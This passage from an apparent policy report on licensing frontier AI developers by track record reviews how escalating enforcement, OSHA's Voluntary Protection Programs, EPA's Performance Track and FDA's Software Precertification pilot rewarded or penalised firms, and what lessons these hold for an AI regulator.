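The speed of promotion also affects compliance. In the original example, if passing an inspection gave a firm only a 50% chance of returning to the good group, firms would spend longer in the bad group and overall compliance would rise from 29% to 44%. At a 30% chance, compliance would be 57%. At 20%, it would fall to zero, because returning to the good group would be so hard that firms would give up and pay the fines.

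People don't respond as sharply as the model predicts. Cason and Gangadharan had 114 undergraduates play firms for small cash payments. In one version of the game, complying cost 200, the expected fine in the bad group was 150, and passing an inspection there gave a 90% chance of returning to the good group. The model predicts no compliance in the good group and full compliance in the bad one. The students complied 11% of the time in the good group and 63% in the bad one. They also broke the rules more often when the chance of return was lower, but compliance didn't suddenly collapse.

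Harrington's argument also assumes that firms are identical and that the regulator knows their compliance costs. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, shows that the results may not hold without these assumptions. In *Regulatory Dealing* (1999), Heyes and Rickman explain the original puzzle differently. They argue that an agency may overlook violations in some contexts in exchange for better compliance in others. Ayres and Braithwaite would say that many managers comply simply because it is the law.

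In the model, inspectors also never make mistakes. Cason and Gangadharan mention a variant with a third group, for habitual offenders, that firms can never leave. This can cut violations dramatically, but if inspectors sometimes wrongly accuse compliant firms, every firm eventually ends up in that group. A licensing system with permanent demotion would have the same flaw, so demoted developers must be able to regain their standing.

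### Air pollution in the United States

*Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) estimates how much escalating inspections and fines achieves under the US Clean Air Act. The Environmental Protection Agency treats each plant as compliant, a regular violator or a "high priority violator", and it inspects and fines the last group hardest. One Texas oil refinery entered that group in 2011, after someone closed a valve that should have stayed open and caused a leak. When the refinery had a minor release in 2012, similar to some earlier ones, the regulator doubled the fine. The refinery left the group in 2013, after investing twice in pollution control and monitoring.

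Blundell and colleagues used records of 107,705 plants in seven industries from 2007 to 2013. Plants complied in 95.6% of the quarterly observations, and only 4.2% of plants were ever high priority violators. High priority violators paid about 13 times as much in fines as regular violators, but their pollution did only 1.7 times as much damage.

Blundell and colleagues inferred what pollution controls cost each plant from its behaviour, because the data don't include those costs. If a plant installs new equipment when it expects heavy fines, but not when it expects slightly lighter ones, its choices show roughly what the equipment costs it. For the most common type of plant, an investment was about as costly as a $450,000 fine. The researchers then simulated how plants with these costs would respond to different fines.

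In the main simulation, regular and high priority violators pay the same fines, total fines stay the same, and high priority status has no cost of its own. The share of plants with that status rises from 1.4% to 30.8%, and pollution damages rise by 164%. To keep damages at their original level without escalation, the regulator would have to raise fines by 519%, from an average of $320 per plant per quarter to $1,980. Under the existing escalation, doubling the fines for high priority violators would cut damages by only 3.3%.

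The exact sizes are uncertain. Without escalation, the estimated damages are $4.0 million per plant per quarter, with a standard error of $1.2 million.

This is a structural estimate, which means it comes from fitting a model to firms' decisions under the rules they faced, then calculating what they would do under other rules. Unlike an experiment, which compares firms that actually faced different rules, this method can estimate the effects of policies that no regulator has tried, but only if the model is right. This model assumes that plants correctly anticipate how the regulator will behave, and it keeps the inspection policy fixed while the fines change.

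Another of its assumptions matters more for a track-record licence. In the model, violations happen to a compliant plant by chance, and its only choice is whether and when to invest in cleaning up afterwards. The 164% therefore reflects how escalation gets known offenders to clean up, not whether fear of losing good standing makes a compliant plant more careful. The licence needs that second effect, which is missing from Harrington's model.

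Some evidence comes from Florida, where the EPA found in 2012 that the state's penalties for high priority violations were too low. Florida then raised those penalties substantially and changed little for plants without such violations. *When Threats Become Credible* (Blundell, 2019) compared the state's manufacturing plants with similar ones in other states, including Alabama, Georgia and South Carolina. Compliance improved among all groups of Florida plants, even those the higher penalties didn't directly affect, and emissions fell by about 31%.

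Compliance improved by between 0.15% and 43.1%, with the largest improvement among plants that had already been in violation. The threat seems to have changed how regular violators behaved, since they were one step away from the higher penalties, but the figures are much weaker evidence that it changed plants in good standing. This comparison doesn't depend on a model of how plants reason. But it covers one change in one state, and Blundell says that the results don't rule out other explanations. For example, plants might have taken the EPA's review as a sign that Florida was getting tougher in general.

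Publicity also seems to help. The EPA kept an internal watch list of high-priority violators that were slow to fix their problems, and some of the names became public from late 2011. Evans (2016) found in *The Clean Air Act Watch List* that getting onto the list reduced a plant's probability of violation by 10 to 15 percentage points, and that the list's publication reduced it by 15 to 23 points. An AI regulator could publish each developer's tier at almost no cost.

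### Does a bad record predict the next violation?

Even if a licence didn't change anyone's behaviour, it could still help sort safe developers from dangerous ones, but only if past conduct predicts future conduct.

Polluting plants do behave better, up to a point, when their past conduct decides how they are treated. According to Blundell and colleagues, inspectors or the plants themselves found a new violation in 0.32% of quarters at compliant plants, 3.24% at regular violators and 9.34% at high priority violators. The rate at high priority violators is 29 times the rate at compliant plants. But inspectors also visited high priority violators nearly five times as often as compliant plants, and more inspections uncover more violations. Dividing violations by inspections reduces the gap to about sixfold. That correction is crude, and some of the remaining gap may come from old faults that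 a plant hadn't yet fixed.

Previously compliant plants were so numerous, though, that they accounted for more than half of all new violations, which a regulator watching only known offenders would have missed.

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) used past injuries to decide where to send inspectors. According to Johnson, Levine and Toffel's appendix to *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, OSHA's main target list each year held the roughly 3,500 surveyed workplaces with the worst injury rates. For every 100 full-time workers, these workplaces averaged 12.8 injuries that led to time off, restricted work or a transfer, compared with 2.3 across the private sector. The 2008 list relied on injuries from 2006, so the data were old by the time inspectors arrived.

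Many local offices couldn't inspect every workplace on their lists, so OSHA's software picked workplaces at random, which created a natural experiment. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, found that an inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries (9%) over the next five years. They estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many by using machine learning to choose the workplaces where an inspection would help most. Choosing the workplaces with the most predicted injuries would have prevented nearly as many.

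Johnson and colleagues explain the difference in *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024). A workplace with a bad record may no longer be among the most dangerous, and inspecting the most dangerous workplaces may not produce the largest improvements. The first problem matters more for licensing, because the regulator has to judge how dangerous a developer's next model will be. A past record can help with that, but a regulator that relied on it alone would ignore better information.

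A firm's record can also make it look better or worse than it is. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* describes how targeting by injury rate alone sent inspectors to many firms that turned out to be fully compliant. This targeting also missed dangerous firms that had reported their injuries inaccurately or whose hazards had not yet caused serious harm.

A firm's record may depend on who keeps it, even when the record is honest. Lin, Anderson, Ho and others at Stanford (2021) studied an EPA effort to reduce Clean Water Act violations and found that arbitrary differences between states affected which facilities the effort focused on.

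### Punishing bad records and rewarding good ones

All of this evidence concerns firms with bad records. A plant under the Clean Air Act starts in good standing and loses it by breaking the rules. In the hypothetical three-tier licence, a developer starts in the lowest tier and moves up by building a good record. Both schemes treat firms with good records better than firms with bad ones, but they can affect safety differently.

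In Harrington's model, a regulator can give firms more reason to leave the bad group by treating the good group more gently. But in the worked example, halving the chance of inspection in the good group from 0.2 to 0.1 per period means a firm there can break the rules for an average of ten periods before being caught, instead of five, and overall compliance falls from 29% to 17%. A higher fine in the bad group would strengthen the incentive to comply there without that side effect.

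This is an argument against rewarding firms with less scrutiny, but not against other rewards. A regulator could let a developer with a good record release models sooner and still inspect it just as often. The invented licence does this only partly, because it replaces approval before release with an audit afterwards, so the developers with the most freedom are checked later than the others.

Braithwaite (2002), in *Rewards and Regulation*, is sceptical of rewards more generally. He argues that a firm in a competitive market usually has to win customers because it can't fix the market, but a regulator's power mostly has no competitors, so firms put more effort into gaming it. He concludes that punishment is more useful than reward in regulation. But in *Responsive Regulation*, an online account of the theory, he also describes adding a pyramid of supports to the pyramid of sanctions, to build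 on what the best firms do well and then pull the laggards up towards their standard. Several regulators have tried rewarding good performers directly, and their programmes test that idea better than any of the studies above.

Clean records are also harder to interpret than violations, which usually mean that somebody found a problem. A clean record may mean that the firm is careful, that it has been lucky or that nobody has looked. In the Florida data Blundell used, a plant counts as compliant if its status is unknown, which happens when the regulator hasn't evaluated it within the required time. A system of fines would leave that plant alone, but a system of rewards could promote it because its evaluation was overdue.

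## What happened when regulators rewarded their best performers?

Two American agencies have run large programmes that gave privileges to workplaces they judged unusually good. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ran the National Environmental Performance Track from 2000 to 2009. It modelled the programme on the Voluntary Protection Programs (VPP), which OSHA, the workplace safety regulator, started in 1982 and still runs.

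Both programmes were voluntary, and a member that left went back to ordinary regulation. A track-record licence would be compulsory, and the rights it granted would be worth much more. But like EPA and OSHA, a licensing authority would have to decide which firms needed less checking and notice when it had chosen wrongly.

### How Performance Track worked

EPA officials pictured the environmental performance of American firms as a bell curve, with leaders at one end, laggards that broke the law at the other, and most firms in the middle, meeting the legal requirements and doing little else. They hoped that rewarding the leaders would improve performance across the whole curve, because inspectors would have more time for the laggards and average firms would try to earn the rewards.

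To reward the best performers, EPA had to be able to recognise them. Its New England office had already tried a smaller scheme, StarTrack. Coglianese and Nash (2014), in *Performance Track's Postmortem*, quote Ira Leighton, who oversaw StarTrack, as saying that the agency knew how to define a bad performer but not a good one. Leighton said that asking around the agency would produce "ten different views".

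To join Performance Track, a site needed:

- an environmental management system, meaning a set of procedures for setting environmental goals, deciding who is responsible for them and auditing the results;
- no criminal environmental conviction in the past five years and no significant civil violation in the past three;
- past improvement on at least two environmental measures, and commitments to improve on at least four in future;
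- a way of telling its neighbours about its environmental effects and responding to their concerns.

Each site chose its own measures and targets. EPA said only that the targets should be "significant" and go beyond what the law required. None of the requirements limited pollution or compared the site with others in its industry.

EPA admitted members without visiting their sites first. Applicants filled in a 29-page form, and EPA searched its enforcement databases and checked with the Department of Justice. If a form had gaps or errors, EPA helped the applicant fix them. It accepted 783 of 1,044 applications (75%).

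Members then sent in a report every year and reapplied every three years. EPA made about 250 visits over the programme's life, so it saw fewer than a third of the sites it had admitted. In 2003 it visited 24 members and found that 15 had substandard management systems, which their forms had not revealed. EPA asked sites with such problems to withdraw, and in 2004 it began to require an independent audit of each system, after which the problems declined. An AI regulator could easily make EPA's original mistake by reading developers' published safety frameworks without ever visiting the developers.

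In return, members got a certificate, a flag to fly outside the plant and meetings with senior officials. EPA gave them low priority for routine inspections and let them file some air pollution reports less often. They could also keep hazardous waste on site for two or three times the usual period. Coglianese and Nash estimate that these privileges saved each member an average of about $1,350 a year. In a 2006 survey, members ranked regulatory benefits last among 12 possible reasons for joining.

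EPA couldn't deliver all of the benefits by itself, because states do much of the inspecting. By September 2006 only 15 states had agreed to give members low priority for inspections. One obstacle was that EPA judged state agencies partly by how many inspections they did, so a state that inspected members less often would look less active.

Performance Track's rewards were too small to show how hard a company would work for the right to release a valuable product months earlier. The program is better evidence on whether a regulator can tell which firms deserve a reward.

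### Were the members top performers?

EPA called the programme's members "top performers" for as long as the programme ran. Coglianese and Nash, whose research EPA partly funded, tested that description using application records, matched case studies and a survey.

They first looked at whether EPA had picked the better applicants. About 200 applicants reported to the Toxics Release Inventory, where heavy users of toxic chemicals must register their releases. Among these, the sites that EPA admitted released an average of 0.9 million to 3 million pounds a year less than those that it rejected or that withdrew, depending on which other characteristics the analysis controlled for. EPA hadn't used the register in its screening, so its other criteria seem to have picked out lower emitters by accident. But when the researchers weighted the releases by the risk to people nearby, they found no statistically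 significant difference.

A comparison among applicants also can't show whether members did better than firms that never applied. EPA collected no information from those firms, so it couldn't have known whether its members were leaders.

EPA's Inspector General made a rough comparison in 2007. Coglianese and Nash report that 22 of 27 members in the sample released less toxic material than the average for their industry, but 13 of 35 had more compliance problems than average. EPA said the results confirmed that members "lead their peers". They are some evidence that most members were better than average, but they don't show that members were near the top, because the Inspector General didn't say how far above average they were.

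The results looked worse for members once the researchers took risk into account. A consulting firm working for Coglianese and Nash used an EPA model to rank 129 members against all the other sites in the register. The model estimates the danger from each site's releases, based on how toxic the chemicals are and how many people they might reach. The firm found that 64% of members fell in the riskier half of the ranking, compared with the 50% expected if members had been typical.

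EPA was therefore reducing inspections at sites where a failure would, on average, have hurt more people. The ranking doesn't show that members were careless, because it makes no allowance for a plant's size or industry. A large, well-run chemical works near a city would rank poorly. An AI regulator could likewise reduce oversight where a failure would hurt more people if it gave a careful developer the same freedom for its most dangerous model as for its least dangerous one.

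The Inspector General also checked 30 members' commitments and found that only two members had met all of theirs by the end of a three-year cycle. EPA replied that many of the commitments were "stretch goals" and that the members had met over half of them. That is a reasonable defence, because a site that misses an ambitious target may achieve more than one that meets an easy target. But since members wrote their own targets, EPA could learn little from whether they met them. A licensing system that demoted developers for breaking their own safety frameworks would have a similar weakness, and it would give careful developers a reason to promise less.

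### What set the members apart

For the case studies, Coglianese and Nash picked five members at random from one region and matched each with a site that had never applied. They matched the sites by industry, number of employees, compliance history and surrounding community. All ten sites had gone at least two years without a recorded violation, and nine had reduced their toxic releases over time.

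Interviews with the ten environmental managers revealed no significant difference in how well member and non-member sites protected the environment, but the two groups dealt with outsiders differently. Managers at member sites had bosses who liked voluntary programmes, and they worked at their relationships with regulators and community groups. Some described membership as advertising, and one hoped it would help the plant live down a "tainted past". Managers at non-member sites had little interest in a partnership with EPA, with one saying "You just can't do everything", and they wanted the government to set clear minimum standards.

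Five pairs are too few to prove much, but the survey pointed the same way. It drew 678 completed responses, 153 of them from a list of everyone who had applied to Performance Track and the rest from a random sample of sites in four industries. Some of the differences were large:

| | Applicants | Never applied |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of government recognition (average score) | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| How often the site asks community or environmental groups for their views (average score) | 3.1 | 2.3 |
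| Concern that joining would bring closer government scrutiny (average score) | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| Value of exemption from inspections (average score) | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Active in another voluntary programme | 75% | 31% |

Applicants and the random sample valued exemption from inspections equally. This is evidence against the suspicion that firms joined to avoid inspections, though a firm with that motive might not admit it in a survey. Response rates were also low, at 33% for applicants and 21% for the random sample.

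Coglianese and Nash conclude that Performance Track attracted "extroverts", firms that weren't bad performers but stood out for wanting the government to notice them. This finding weakens the case for identifying safe AI developers by how much they publish or how readily they cooperate with officials. Both are useful to a regulator, but a quieter company could be just as safe.

EPA credited the programme with large improvements, including saving 2.87 billion gallons of water, but never showed that members had improved faster than other firms. In one year's report, about 86% of members' commitments concerned waste, energy, air emissions, water or materials, and most improvements of these kinds can save a company money anyway. Managers told researchers that joining had been easy because they were already doing most of what EPA asked.

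There is also no sign that the programme raised performance across sites generally. In the survey, 52% of sites outside the programme had never heard of it, so they could not have been working towards its rewards. Another 26% knew only a little about it. This problem is unlikely to recur with frontier AI developers, because there are only a handful of them and they would certainly know about a licence that applied to them.

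EPA's aims also included building trust with industry and with people living near the plants. Borck, Coglianese and Nash (2008) report in *Evaluating the Social Effects of Environmental Leadership Programs* that members gave a friendly relationship with regulators as their main reason for joining. They say an agency would struggle to show that trust had grown, because more complaints from neighbours, for example, could mean that relations are getting worse or that people who used to ignore the plant have started talking to it. They add that exempting members from routine inspections could make the public more suspicious of the firms and the agency.

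### The participation paradox

EPA wanted Performance Track to grow, but it had only 547 members when it closed. About 700,000 American sites held environmental permits, so it had reached less than 0.1% of them. Its managers kept trying to attract more firms by offering bigger rewards. Coglianese and Nash argue that this approach was bound to fail, because voluntary programmes with bigger rewards tend to have fewer members. They call this the participation paradox, and three of EPA's best-known programmes fit the pattern:

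| Programme | What a participant got | What it had to do | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33/50 | A certificate | Write a letter promising to cut releases of any of 17 chemicals | Nearly 1,300 companies |
| Performance Track | Publicity, fewer inspections, lighter reporting | Meet the four entry requirements | 547 sites at closure |
| Project XL | A waiver of almost any environmental rule | Negotiate an agreement with EPA and community groups | About 50 sites |

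The bigger the reward, the more it embarrasses the agency if a member turns out not to deserve it, so officials make the programme harder to join. Meeting the tougher requirements then costs most firms more than the reward is worth. Intel's agreement under Project XL took 100 meetings of four to six hours each. EPA also had to issue a special regulation for each site that received a waiver.

In 2005 EPA proposed more benefits for members of Performance Track. Environmental groups objected that the program's entry criteria didn't ensure performance good enough to justify the added benefits, and EPA adopted only modest changes.

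Coglianese and Nash looked for the same pattern in 29 EPA programmes, scoring each from one to three on how hard it was to join and how large the reward was. SunWise, which sent out information about sun protection, had about 13,000 members, while Sustainable Futures, which offered chemical companies relief from some testing rules, had eight. This comparison is weak because far more organisations might want information about sun protection than develop new chemicals. Coglianese and Nash acknowledge that they couldn't control for the number of eligible members.

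State programmes with several tiers offer a fairer test, because the same firms can choose between the tiers. In North Carolina, 97 sites were in the lowest tier in 2011, and a little more than a dozen were in each of the two higher ones. Virginia had 150 members in its easiest tier and 38 in its hardest, while Wisconsin had 82 and 6. Some of this imbalance is to be expected, since a top tier that everyone could reach would be pointless, but the extra rewards at the top clearly weren't enough to persuade many firms to move up.

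Only part of the paradox would carry over to AI licensing. A factory could ignore Performance Track without penalty, but a frontier developer in the bottom tier of the invented licence would need the regulator's approval for every model, so moving up would probably be worth a lot of effort. But the officials' incentives would be much the same. If they expected to be blamed for a disaster caused by a top-tier developer, they might raise the requirements until nobody qualified. That would be safe, but developers would stop trying to qualify.

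### OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs

OSHA examines applicants much more closely than EPA did. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the requirements in *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009). A site must have run a safety management system for at least a year, with committed managers, involved workers, thorough hazard analysis, preventive controls and training. It must have no open enforcement case and no wilful violation in the past three years. Its injury and illness rates must be below its industry's average for at least one of the last three years.

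Three to five people then spend about four days at the site, interviewing workers and managers and checking the injury figures. Some are OSHA-trained volunteers from other member sites. OSHA therefore had a site visit and a comparison with the rest of the industry to inform its choice of members, and EPA had neither when it chose its own.

There are three levels: Star for exemplary sites, Merit for good sites that need some improvement, and Star Demonstration for unusual workplaces such as temporary construction sites. In practice the levels did little to distinguish sites, because more than 95% of those in the federally managed programme were at the Star level.

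The main privilege is exemption from programmed inspections, the routine ones that OSHA schedules without a complaint or accident. OSHA still inspects a member after a death, a serious injury or a worker's complaint. It also reviews Star sites every three to five years, and every member must report its injury rates each year. On paper, this is a sensible way for a regulator to check good firms less often while still monitoring them.

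The program's weak point was its response when a member's record got worse. GAO found that 12% of sites had at least one three-year average injury rate above the average for their industry. One site reported a rate of 10.0 when its industry's average was 2.4. Another had also been above average in each of the previous four years and was still a Star site.

GAO also examined what OSHA did after deaths at member sites. Between January 2003 and August 2008, 32 people died in incidents at 30 sites. After a death, the regional office had to review the site's safety system and decide whether the site should stay in the programme. The programme's files contained no record of any such review, so GAO asked the regional staff what they had done. They had put five sites on conditional status for a year, and another five had withdrawn voluntarily. Three more were still awaiting the results of OSHA's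 investigations. The other 17 stayed in the programme until their next scheduled review.

One of those 17 sites had three fatal incidents in about five years. At another, OSHA inspectors found ten violations related to a death, seven of them serious, and the site kept its Star status.

OSHA failed in how it responded to deaths at VPP sites: it often left a site's privileges unchanged and kept no record of why in the programme's files. The deaths alone don't show that members were more dangerous than other workplaces, because VPP sites employed more than 885,000 people by 2008, and some workers would probably have died in accidents even if every site had deserved its place.

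### Up to six years to lose a place

GAO recommended better records and tighter control over OSHA's regional offices, and OSHA agreed. Four years later, *Voluntary Protection Program* (2013), by the Department of Labor's Office of Inspector General, found that many of the problems remained. Of 1,834 members in the 2012 fiscal year, 236 (13%) had high injury rates or citations for breaking safety rules, and most of them stayed in the programme.

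Of the 236 sites, 157 had injury rates above their industry's average, 108 of them for three years running and the other 49 for two. OSHA had inspected the other 79 after deaths, severe injuries, complaints or referrals, and had cited them for serious, wilful or repeat violations. OSHA's policy didn't require anyone to find out what had caused the serious violations.

Most of the sites with high injury rates stayed in the programme because OSHA was following its own rules. It measured a site's injuries over three years, or over the best three of four years if the site was small. OSHA had to act only after that period, and it began by giving the site two more years to carry out a plan for reducing its rates. A small site whose injury rate rose above average in January 2020 could therefore have stayed until the end of 2025, and those six years were the longest the policy allowed. The auditors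 didn't measure how long sites actually stayed.

Averaging injury rates over several years makes a regulator less likely to expel a workplace for bad luck. A workplace with 50 employees may have one injury in a typical year and three in an unlucky one. The Inspector General accepted the three-year average but said that OSHA had never justified waiting so long to act. OSHA replied that injury rates were only one of many factors and that a site with an above-average rate wasn't necessarily failing to protect its workers.

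That is true, but it fits poorly with the programme's purpose of recognising exemplary sites. The delay would be even harder to defend for AI. The hypothetical licence would let a developer move from the bottom tier to the top in two years, and a company that kept its top-tier rights for six years after its record turned bad could release several generations of models in that time.

OSHA also had trouble keeping track of its member sites. It used at least 11 databases, which gave totals ranging from 1,743 to 1,859. It was late re-evaluating 200 sites, or 11%, and some of those evaluations were still unfinished a year after they were due.

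### Did VPP make workplaces safer?

None of the evaluations that GAO and the Inspector General examined reliably shows what effect the rewards had. OSHA told GAO that the best evidence was the injury rates of the programme's members, which were about 50% below their industries' averages. But OSHA admits sites partly because their rates are low, so members would look safer than average even if the programme did nothing for them. OSHA hadn't compared members with similar sites outside the programme, which it would have needed to do to measure the programme's effect.

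The reported rates weren't reliable either. GAO found that 35% of the sampled sites with usable data had reported a rate that differed from the one OSHA recorded during its own visit. One site had reported no injuries when the true rate was 1.7. Some workers said managers used the programme's requirements to pressure them not to report injuries.

OSHA did commission a study from Gallup, published in 2005. Only 34% of the sites completed the questionnaire, and Gallup didn't check the injury figures those sites reported. Two-thirds of the report was about members' mentoring and outreach, which are weak evidence of whether workers were safer. GAO judged the findings unreliable. OSHA acknowledged the study's limitations but had no plans to commission another.

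So the audits don't rule out that VPP works well. Sites may have improved a lot while preparing to apply, and some workers told GAO that membership had helped fix hazards they had been complaining about for years. After more than 25 years, OSHA still couldn't say how common such improvements were or whether they lasted.

### The new top level

OSHA has since added a higher level. Its latest policy manual for the programme, dated June 16, 2026 in OSHA's *Directives Search*, replaced one from January 2020. Safety+Health's *OSHA updates VPP policy on safety and health management systems* reports that sites must now have seven elements in their safety systems instead of four. The new elements include regular evaluation of the safety programme and coordination with contractors and staffing agencies.

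The manual also creates VPP Elite for sites that have held Star status for at least 15 consecutive years and meet some other criteria (J. J. Keller, *OSHA updates VPP policy*, 2026). OSHA ranks Elite as the highest level. Below VPP is the Safety Champions Program, which has introductory, intermediate and advanced steps.

OSHA's Elite tier is one of the few real examples of a regulator basing a tier on how long a firm has kept a good record. Its value depends on whether OSHA removes Star status from sites that no longer deserve it. A Star site might go through only three to five full reviews in 15 years. If OSHA still runs the programme as it did when GAO and the Inspector General reviewed it, some sites could reach Elite because OSHA had not demoted them. The tier's other criteria may guard against this.

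The manual also has new language on medical access orders, according to Occupational Health & Safety (2026). This may help OSHA's regional offices check the injury rates that sites report. GAO had found that in almost 80% of cases, the offices couldn't do this properly because they hadn't obtained the written approval they needed to look at workers' medical records. The members' association supports the new manual.

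OSHA still runs VPP under its own directives. Several Congresses have considered bills to write the programme into law, but none has passed one. A statute would make it harder for a future administration to abolish VPP, though it could also make bad rules harder to change.

### Where both programmes went wrong

Both agencies lacked good data on how their members compared with everyone else. EPA collected figures only from firms that wanted a reward. OSHA could use industry averages, but it relied on injury rates that it often failed to verify. A compulsory licence could avoid much of this problem by requiring every developer to report the same incidents in the same way, whether or not it was seeking promotion. The comparison group would still be small, because few companies work at the frontier.

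Firms also chose whether to apply, which made it hard to tell what the programmes had achieved, because a firm that volunteers for extra scrutiny may already be improving for its own reasons. An AI licence that covered every frontier developer would largely remove this bias, but it would leave no unlicensed developers for comparison. A regulator would have to compare companies' behaviour before and after the licence began, which would be hard because AI is changing so quickly.

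Regulators rarely expelled poor performers. Over the life of Performance Track, EPA asked 82 sites, about a tenth of all those it admitted, to leave or refused to renew their membership. Coglianese and Nash examined the reasons for 49 of these cases and found that the most common was failure to send in an annual report. In more than 30 years of VPP, up to early 2013, OSHA had asked only 22 sites to leave. It probably pushed out more than that, because another 979 had left voluntarily and its policy was to request a withdrawal before terminating a site.

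Both agencies had an interest in leaving members alone. EPA had told the public that its members were the best in the country, so expelling one meant admitting a mistake. It originally planned a second, more demanding tier but struggled to decide what to require of sites in it. Some officials also worried that a higher tier would suggest existing members weren't at the top, and EPA dropped the idea.

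OSHA gave its regional offices yearly targets for new members, and the number of member sites doubled between 2003 and 2008. In 2008, it also made the injury-rate requirement easier to meet. OSHA enrolled seven of its own local offices as members to set an example to other federal agencies. The regional offices that had to meet the recruitment targets also had to decide whether a site should remain a member after a death there. An AI regulator could avoid some of this conflict by having one office promote developers and another decide on demotions, and by setting no targets for how many companies reach the top tier.

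Performance Track ended because of politics. In December 2008 the *Philadelphia Inquirer* quoted Lisa Jackson, soon to be President Obama's first EPA administrator, calling it one of "those window-dressing programs". Jackson took office in January 2009 and announced the closure in March. All 547 remaining members lost their status that May, whatever their records. That was more than six times the number EPA had removed for falling short over the programme's life.

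## Can a regulator approve the firm and skip the product?

EPA and OSHA rewarded their best performers mainly with publicity and fewer inspections. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, considered giving software companies a much bigger reward, the right to sell some medical products without FDA review. It explored the idea in the Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) pilot from 2017 to 2022, but no company received that right. Pre-Cert is the closest precedent for a track-record licence in software.

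### Why FDA wanted to judge companies

FDA normally reviews devices one at a time and sorts them into three classes by risk. Most devices in the middle class need a clearance called a 510(k), which the maker gets by showing that the new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If there is no equivalent and the risk is low or moderate, the maker can use a route called De Novo, which creates a new category. Later devices can then claim to be equivalent to the first one in that category.

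Congress set up this system in 1976, with hardware in mind. According to FDA's *Software Precertification Program* (2019), the fullest account of the Pre-Cert plan, hardware makers modify a product every few months or years, while software developers do so every few weeks or months. Software companies also describe in each submission how they write and test code in general, so FDA reads much the same material with each new product. Under Pre-Cert, FDA would have checked that material once per company.

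Nine companies took part, including Apple, Fitbit and Johnson & Johnson, according to Healthcare Dive. The FDA stopped at nine because a paperwork law requires agencies to get approval from the White House budget office before asking ten or more people or firms identical questions.

### How precertification would have worked

A company would have started with an "excellence appraisal", in which FDA staff, or perhaps an accredited outside body, spent two to five days examining how it worked. They would have judged it on five principles: product quality, patient safety, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity and a "proactive culture", which meant looking for problems and learning from them. The company would have chosen its own measures, such as how often old bugs came back after an update, and shown the appraisers the results.

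The company would also have chosen which part of its business FDA appraised. FDA allowed this because divisions of a large company can differ a lot, but the choice would have let a company put forward its best division. An AI developer with the same choice could leave its riskiest team out of the appraisal.

FDA proposed two levels of precertification. In FDA's *Software Precertification Program Model*, an early sketch, Level 1 was for companies with good quality systems but little or no experience in health care. By 2019, FDA had broadened this to companies with a limited track record of developing, delivering and maintaining products. Level 2 required a "proven" record. Both levels required excellence on all five principles, so they differed in the track record required, but FDA didn't specify how many products or years would make a record "proven".

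The next step, "review determination", combined the company's level with the risk of the product. FDA used an international scale that runs from type I to type IV. A product's type depends on how serious the patient's condition is and how much the software influences treatment. For new products, the proposal was:

| Type | Example of what the software does | Level 1 company | Level 2 company |
|---|---|---|---|
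| I | Lists treatment options for a serious condition | No review | No review |
| II | Spots early signs of a serious condition | Streamlined review | No review |
| III | Diagnoses a serious condition | Streamlined review | Streamlined review |
| IV | Diagnoses a life-threatening condition | Streamlined review | Streamlined review |

Companies at either level could have made minor changes without a review. A Level 2 company could also have made major changes to a type III product without one.

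The FDA therefore never proposed to let even the best companies launch their riskiest products without review. The invented three-tier licence goes further, since a developer in its top tier can release any model based on its own safety case. A licence that followed Pre-Cert would let an established developer skip review for its less dangerous models but still require review of each new frontier model.

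In a streamlined review, the company would have left out the documents about its general development process. FDA would still have examined the clinical data, the product's likely hazards, how an attacker might break into it, and its performance tests. The agency hoped to decide faster than usual and considered having reviewers look at the software by screen sharing.

After launch, the company would have monitored how its products performed and sent FDA regular summaries, perhaps every quarter. Recurring harm to patients, a merger, a reorganisation or a move into a new area of medicine could have triggered a new appraisal. A trigger like the last one would be useful in an AI licence too, for when a developer's new model can do something dangerous that its earlier ones couldn't.

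### The mock reviews

FDA began by testing the plan on products it had already reviewed. Staff kept only the parts of the old submissions that a streamlined review would include, then added a mock appraisal summary based on public comments and visits to the pilot companies. Experienced reviewers considered whether they could have made a decision from this smaller package, and FDA reported in a mid-2019 update that they generally could.

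This was a fairly weak test. Because the summary was a composite, the test could show whether reviewers felt able to decide without the usual process documents, but not whether companies with good appraisals made safer products.

FDA then tried the plan on new products. Teams that included software, clinical and compliance experts spent three or four days appraising each volunteer company. Other staff compared a mock streamlined review with the normal one. The normal review always decided whether a company could sell its product, so the experiment exposed patients to no extra risk.

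The results were less encouraging this time. According to FDA's *Developing the Software Precertification Program* (2020), reviewers worked without some of the usual software documents and differed in which of them they needed to reach a result comparable to a normal review. FDA also found many measures of how people used a product and how well it ran, but had more trouble finding measures of whether it improved people's health.

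### What FDA concluded

*The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), FDA's final report on the pilot, lists some practical problems. FDA had collected 250 indicators and metrics and sorted them into nine groups: complaints, data quality, defects, user activity, regression testing (checking that an update hasn't broken anything), releases, rollbacks, services and security. But it had not decided which indicators and metrics a company had to do well on, or how well.

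FDA set no criteria before the first appraisals because it didn't want to constrain the design too early. The results were too vague to support regulatory decisions. Companies also supplied different kinds of information, which made it hard to develop a method that gave consistent results. Performance Track had a similar problem because each site chose its own targets. FDA concluded that any future scheme should define its criteria beforehand and use specially trained appraisal teams.

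Another finding was that reviewers could use either a bare statement that a company was precertified or a detailed report on its appraisal, but a summary in between raised more questions than it answered. Lenz (2022), in *FDA's Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?*, noted that writing the detailed report might be as much work as preparing the documents it replaced. If so, precertification would save time mainly where reviewers were willing to take the appraisal on trust.

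Some results were more favourable. The FDA learned more from data on how well a company's processes worked than from reading its written procedures. It could also reuse information about those processes in reviews of several of the company's products. An AI regulator could likewise ask for figures on, say, how quickly a developer fixes safety problems, and check the developer's general procedures once rather than with every model.

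FDA found that appraising a company couldn't replace separate reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices. Those reviews were especially valuable for novel and higher-risk products. FDA's wording leaves open whether an appraisal might be enough for some moderate-risk devices. But FDA wasn't ready to rely on an appraisal alone even for low-risk devices, because it needed to do more work to identify which ones that would be enough for.

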